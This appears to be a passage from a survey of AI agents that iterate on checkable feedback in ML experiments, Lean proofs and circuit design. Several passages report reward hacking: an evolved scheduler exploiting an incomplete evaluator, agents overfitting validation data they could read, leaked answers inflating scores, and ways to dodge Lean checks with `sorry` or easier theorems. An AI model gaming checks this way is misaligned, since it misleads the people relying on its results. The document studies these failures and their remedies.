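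Evolution has a clearer advantage in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the programs divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method could make 64 proposals with Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompting alone improved little after the first few programs, while all three versions of evolution kept improving. The simple method that did best in the other study also showed the model earlier programs, so the two results are consistent.

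Even when systems have equal budgets, their results can depend on how the budget is divided into runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, and two other evolutionary systems on five tasks, giving each system 40 separate runs of 200 proposals per task. On one task, finding cheap ways to copy data between cloud centers, EvoX, one of the other two systems, ranked last on the average single run but first when only the best of each system's 40 runs counted. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Most papers report one to three runs, which is too few to establish which system is better.

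The extra runs also uncovered a fault in an evaluator. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. AdaEvolve, the third system, found a program that scored over four times as high as any earlier result. The program scheduled only one transaction, and the evaluator accepted it because it never checked that the schedule was complete. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this, so a study with a single run would have had a 95% chance of missing it.

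## Machine-learning experiments, proofs and hardware

Agents can use the same loop beyond ordinary software to train a prediction model, write a mathematical proof or describe a circuit, as long as a program can check the result. This shows only that the loop's design carries over. A model trained to fix bugs may have learned little that helps with these tasks, and weaknesses such as noisy scores and agents gaming the checks may carry over too.

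### AIDE's tree of solutions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants get training data, such as past demand for rental bikes, and make predictions for a test set whose answers they can't see. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for this work. It writes a Python script that trains a model and measures its score on a validation set, which is data kept out of training.

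AIDE stores every script and its score in a tree. After each run, fixed rules choose the next step:

1. If the tree has too few first drafts, the model writes a new script from scratch.
2. If a script crashed and hasn't used up its repairs, the model reads the error log and fixes it.
3. Otherwise, the model usually makes one change to the best working script, such as a different optimizer.

AIDE makes one change at a time, which shows the effect of each change. It gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. When time runs out, it submits the script with the best validation score.

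All of these parts closely resemble parts of software agents. AIDE makes fresh attempts, limits its repairs and keeps earlier programs to build on, though its rule for choosing among them is much simpler than AlphaEvolve's.

AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of the human entrants on average in 16 fairly simple competitions. More elaborate searches don't always do better. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, and one that simply kept improving its best solution nearly matched the best tree search.

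### Medals on MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a benchmark. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so in those cases the researchers set aside part of the public training data as a new test set. An agent can use a server to check whether its predictions have the right format, but the server doesn't return a score.

The grading program compares the agent's final score with the human leaderboard and awards the medal that score would have won. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. With 250 to 999 teams, the top 100 get a medal, which is a third of the teams in a competition with 300. The main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal. Agents have an advantage over many human entrants, who competed years earlier with older methods.

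In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with a scaffold called MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements for up to 24 hours. o1-preview with AIDE had the best result, 16.9%.

By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. Each figure comes from a single run, and they differ by four medals.

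Leaked answers have inflated some other scores. The leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* lists one entry from February 2026 at 77.8% but marks it as using leaked test answers. The best entries without that mark scored 61.3%. One leak is in a task to predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed. The data includes a field for the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists four tasks with leaks of this kind, so they could account for at most 5.3 points of any score.

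### Finding out what limits the score

Before Pro² Agent writes a full solution, it examines the data, measures how long processing takes and searches for published methods. It then lists the problems that probably limit performance, with possible solutions and its confidence in each. Each experiment tests one of these solutions, and the agent uses the result to update both its confidence and its code.

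Chen and colleagues compared this with two simpler agents that used the same models and tools. The table shows the share of medals on the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | First complete solution | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code directly | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| Searches for methods first | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| Pro² Agent | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Pro² Agent's first solution beat the best of five from either of the others. The comparison is by number of solutions, so it doesn't show the gain for equal computing time. But the result fits Olausson and colleagues' finding that, in bug repair, a better explanation of the error made the next attempt more likely to succeed.

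Competitions come with clean data and a clear measure of success, and agents do worse on more open-ended research. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested whether five models could develop new machine-learning methods when given the code of strong human ones. The agents usually failed to match the best human method, and further rounds narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

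Agents also trail human teams at turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. On PostTrainBench, which tests this, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code averaged 41.8 points, compared with 51.1 for the developers' official versions of the models.

### Choosing on the same validation set

As with noisy timings, a model may get the best validation score by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has 500 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 would score about 84.5%. With 5,000 examples, it would score about 81.4%. Real models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

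This can make a longer search look better while its submission gets worse. Chan and colleagues saw AIDE sometimes lose medals during long runs because it had switched to a script that did worse on the test set. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points.

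They then tested whether overfitting was really the cause, meaning that the agent had adapted its models to the particular examples in the validation set. Earlier agents had usually measured their own scores, often on a different random split each time. The AIRA2 scaffold fixes the split and hides the answers from the agent. It uses 80% of the labeled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% only to choose the final submission. A separate program scores the agent's work and shows it only the result.

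On 30 competitions, the system with fixed, hidden scoring beat 71.8% of human entrants on average after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. When the agents scored themselves, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%, so the extra two days brought no gain. (The paper's text credits the new scoring with 13.0 and 18.4 points, a little less than these differences.)

Choosing the final model on the data used for the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unused data. If the agent had overfitted to the search data, unused data should have worked much better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame noise and faulty scoring rather than overfitting. In one of their examples, a bug gave a model a perfect validation score, which no later model could beat, so the search could make no more progress.

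Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, explain why ordinary use of a validation set can be fairly safe. They told an agent only whether each new model beat its previous best, and it did at least as well as when it saw the full scores. With so little feedback, an agent can't learn much about individual validation examples. For a model's error rate, the gap between the validation result and the true value at the j-th improvement is, with high probability, at most

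ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of validation examples, N_j is the number of feedback sequences that could lead to the j-th improvement, and δ_j is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 5,000 examples, up to 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and a total risk of 5%, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

That protection disappears if the agent can read the validation data. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The problem therefore carries over from software, and so do the remedies of hiding the answers and keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach.

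### What Lean tells a proof agent

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs. A proof usually consists of tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones. Here is an invented attempt to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc]
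```

The proof works by induction, so it needs one argument for zero and another for the step from k to k + 1. Lean accepts the argument for zero. For the step, it reports an unsolved goal:

```
k : Nat
ih : 0 + k = k
⊢ 0 + k + 1 = k + 1
```

The line marked `ih` is a fact the proof may use, and the line after ⊢ is the remaining goal. Replacing 0 + k with k would finish the proof, so the agent changes the last tactic to `rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]`, and Lean accepts it.

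This feedback is more useful than most test failures because Lean shows which step is incomplete and what remains to be proved. Some messages are less direct. The repair prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tells the model to fix early syntax errors first, because they can cause later ones, and to compare the expected and actual types when they don't match. The prompt in *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) contains the failed proof, the goal state and Lean's error message, much like the input to a software repair loop.

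*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) also creates training data much as SWE-smith does when it introduces bugs into working projects. The researchers systematically generated 260,000 faulty proofs and paired each with Lean's message, a correction and an explanation of the error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these examples repaired more proofs in a single attempt than the strongest open model they compared it with.

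### What an accepted proof establishes

When no goals remain, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. The result then holds for every n, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Wrong proofs almost never get through, so a proof that passes on the thousandth try is as reliable as one that passes on the first. A patch that passes imperfect tests after many tries, however, may well be wrong.

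The scaffold still has to prevent some shortcuts. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof with only a warning, and an agent that can edit the theorem could replace it with an easier one. The scaffold in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* inserts the model's text into a fixed file, so the model can change only the proof.

The theorem may also be the wrong one. Suppose someone tries to verify the `median` function by asking for a proof that its result always lies between the smallest and largest items of a nonempty list. The first faulty fix averages two items from the list, so the theorem is true of it and Lean would accept a correct proof, even though the function still returns 1.5 for `[1, 2, 3]` instead of 2.

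Mathematical statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean can catch only some mistakes in a statement. *Fix, Not Just Resample* sampled 200 competition problems that had been translated into Lean, and 13 didn't compile. The other 187 did, but that doesn't show whether they match the original problems, so someone who understands both versions has to compare them.

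### Circuits

Digital circuit designers usually write code in a hardware description language such as Verilog to specify what the circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. In the usual workflow, as *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes it, a simulator runs the design on test inputs, a synthesis tool turns it into logic gates, and further tools produce the physical layout. Open-source programs such as Icarus Verilog (a simulator) and Yosys (a synthesis tool) let an agent run all the steps before layout.

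The simplest scaffold needs few changes to work on hardware design. The agent in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) works in the same loop as a software agent, using ordinary Linux commands plus a Verilog compiler and simulator.

*VeriAgent* (2026) divides the work among three agents. A programmer agent writes the Verilog, and a correctness agent runs the simulation and summarizes any errors. Once the design works, a third agent runs the synthesis tool, reads the estimates of area, delay and power, and looks for causes of poor results, such as too many gates in a row. The programmer agent gets advice based on earlier rounds.

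*Alpha-RTL*, another 2026 system, combines the three estimates into one score, as *Alpha-RTL* (2026) shows in its prompts:

M = area × delay × power

Suppose a circuit has an area of 200 µm², a delay of 500 ps and a power use of 40 µW, so M, their product, is 4,000,000. A new version has an area of 220 µm² and a delay of 400 ps, with the same power use. M falls to 3,520,000, which is 12% better, although the circuit is 10% larger. The new version could be useless for a chip with no spare room. These figures are estimated before layout, so the finished chip may differ from them.

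*RTLScout* (2026) uses similar estimates to improve circuits such as a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers. It keeps the best designs from several runs and lessons for later ones, so its search resembles that of the evolutionary systems for algorithms.

Finding the cause of a fault can be harder in hardware than in software because signals change over many clock cycles. A test may report a wrong output in cycle 40 because the circuit stored a wrong value in cycle 12. A waveform, which records each signal over time, can show the earlier error. *SeqFeed* (2026) points out that earlier systems usually gave the model a fixed section of the waveform. If that section started at cycle 30, the agent would never see the cause. The paper proposes letting agents choose which signals and cycles to look at.

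Compiling is quick, but checking a circuit's behavior takes much longer. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of automated chip design, puts verification at over 60% of the design cycle. It describes a system that repairs syntax errors in a fast inner loop and runs simulations and formal checks in a slower outer one. AlphaEvolve runs its tests in stages for the same reason.

### When each experiment takes hours

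*MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes agents that improved the ranking model of a large search system. Each experiment took hours, so the system trained several models in parallel. Even at three hours each, the 1,097 experiments in one series would have taken 137 days to run one at a time.

The agents accepted 325 of the 1,097 changes, or 29.6%, compared with 15.6% in an earlier series. The two series had different goals and limits, so the higher rate doesn't show that the agents improved. Scores on stored data don't always predict how users will react, so Raj adjusted the score to better match past results with real users. In a large test, search volume was 0.23% higher with the best new model than with the existing one. Engineers chose the objective and the direction of the search, and they reviewed the final model.

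Running experiments in parallel only partly makes up for slow feedback. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' tests, eight agents that shared their results beat 76.0% of human entrants on average after 72 hours. Eight agents that always started from scratch gained little from the extra hardware, reaching 65.2% compared with 63.5% for a single agent that built on its own results.

Laboratory work would be harder still, because an experiment can take days and use up materials, and a failed one may not show whether the idea or the procedure was at fault.

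### Whether training on software helps elsewhere

Wei and colleagues tested their Llama model on other tasks after training it on bug repair. They also tested the version trained to copy worked solutions. Its training data included general material.

| Test | Original model | Trained to copy solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
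| Using libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, completion) | 29.1% | 24.3% | 29.1% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Math, strict format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Math, any clear format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

Only the last three rows are outside coding. The 10.5-point gain in math shrinks to 2.8 points when the grader accepts answers in another common format, so most of the gain came from following the expected format. General knowledge hardly changed. Within coding, reinforcement learning didn't improve the use of libraries at all.

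Later studies mostly test skills closer to software repair. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,300 runs in software repositories raised its average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 50.0%. This gain is small, and the original model's score in one of the two scaffolds had a reported spread of 3.9 points. Mehta and colleagues found much larger gains on command-line tasks, including the newer Terminal-Bench 3, which covers science, media and hardware as well as software. But all their tests involved working at a computer terminal or writing code.

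They think the model learned to finish its work more carefully. Before training, its median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so it often missed only a few requirements. Checking every requirement could help with many kinds of work.

Some evidence for this comes from training in the opposite direction, from office work to software. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and web research, none of which involved software, and the model got better at SWE-Bench Pro. Mehta and colleagues report that their own group's training on office work raised the score on that benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. This supports the idea of a general skill, but it doesn't show that training on software improves office work, proofs or circuit design.

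Few studies look for that kind of transfer. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research on training agents uses one domain, typically code or math, and reports gains in the same domain.

### Conditions for transfer

The table compares the domains on five conditions that probably affect how well the loop works. **T** marks a condition that researchers have tested or measured, and **I** marks an inference from how the tools and tasks work. None of these studies compares all the domains with the same model and scaffold, so they don't show how much even the tested conditions matter across domains.

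| Domain | Speed of feedback | Exactness | Does an error show where the fault is? | Can agents split the work? | Gap between score and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | Seconds to minutes (I) | Pass or fail, but some tests are wrong (T) | Partly (I) | Poorly when changes overlap (T) | Large: maintainers would reject about half of passing patches (T) |
| Faster programs | Seconds to minutes (I) | Noisy timings (T) | A profiler finds slow parts, which helps (T) | Separate attempts can help (T) | Large if agents can exploit the timing (T) |
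| Machine-learning experiments | Minutes to hours (I) | Noisy; fixed scoring helps (T) | Rarely (I) | Yes, if agents share results (T) | Usually small with hidden answers, large without (T) |
| Proofs in Lean | Usually seconds to minutes (I) | Exact for the formal statement (I) | Yes, often with the remaining goal (I) | Yes, if the proof has separate parts (I) | None if the statement is right, possibly total if it is wrong (I) |
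| Circuits | Fast for syntax, slow for behavior (I) | Exact for simulated inputs, estimates for area, delay and power (I) | Partly, with waveforms (I) | Yes, if the parts have fixed connections (I) | Depends on the tests and the final layout (I) |
| Search ranking | Hours (T) | Noisy (I) | Rarely (I) | Training runs can be parallel (T) | Stored data doesn't always predict users' behavior (T) |
| Laboratory work | Hours to days (I) | Noisy (I) | Rarely (I) | Yes, with enough equipment (I) | Depends on what the experiment measures (I) |
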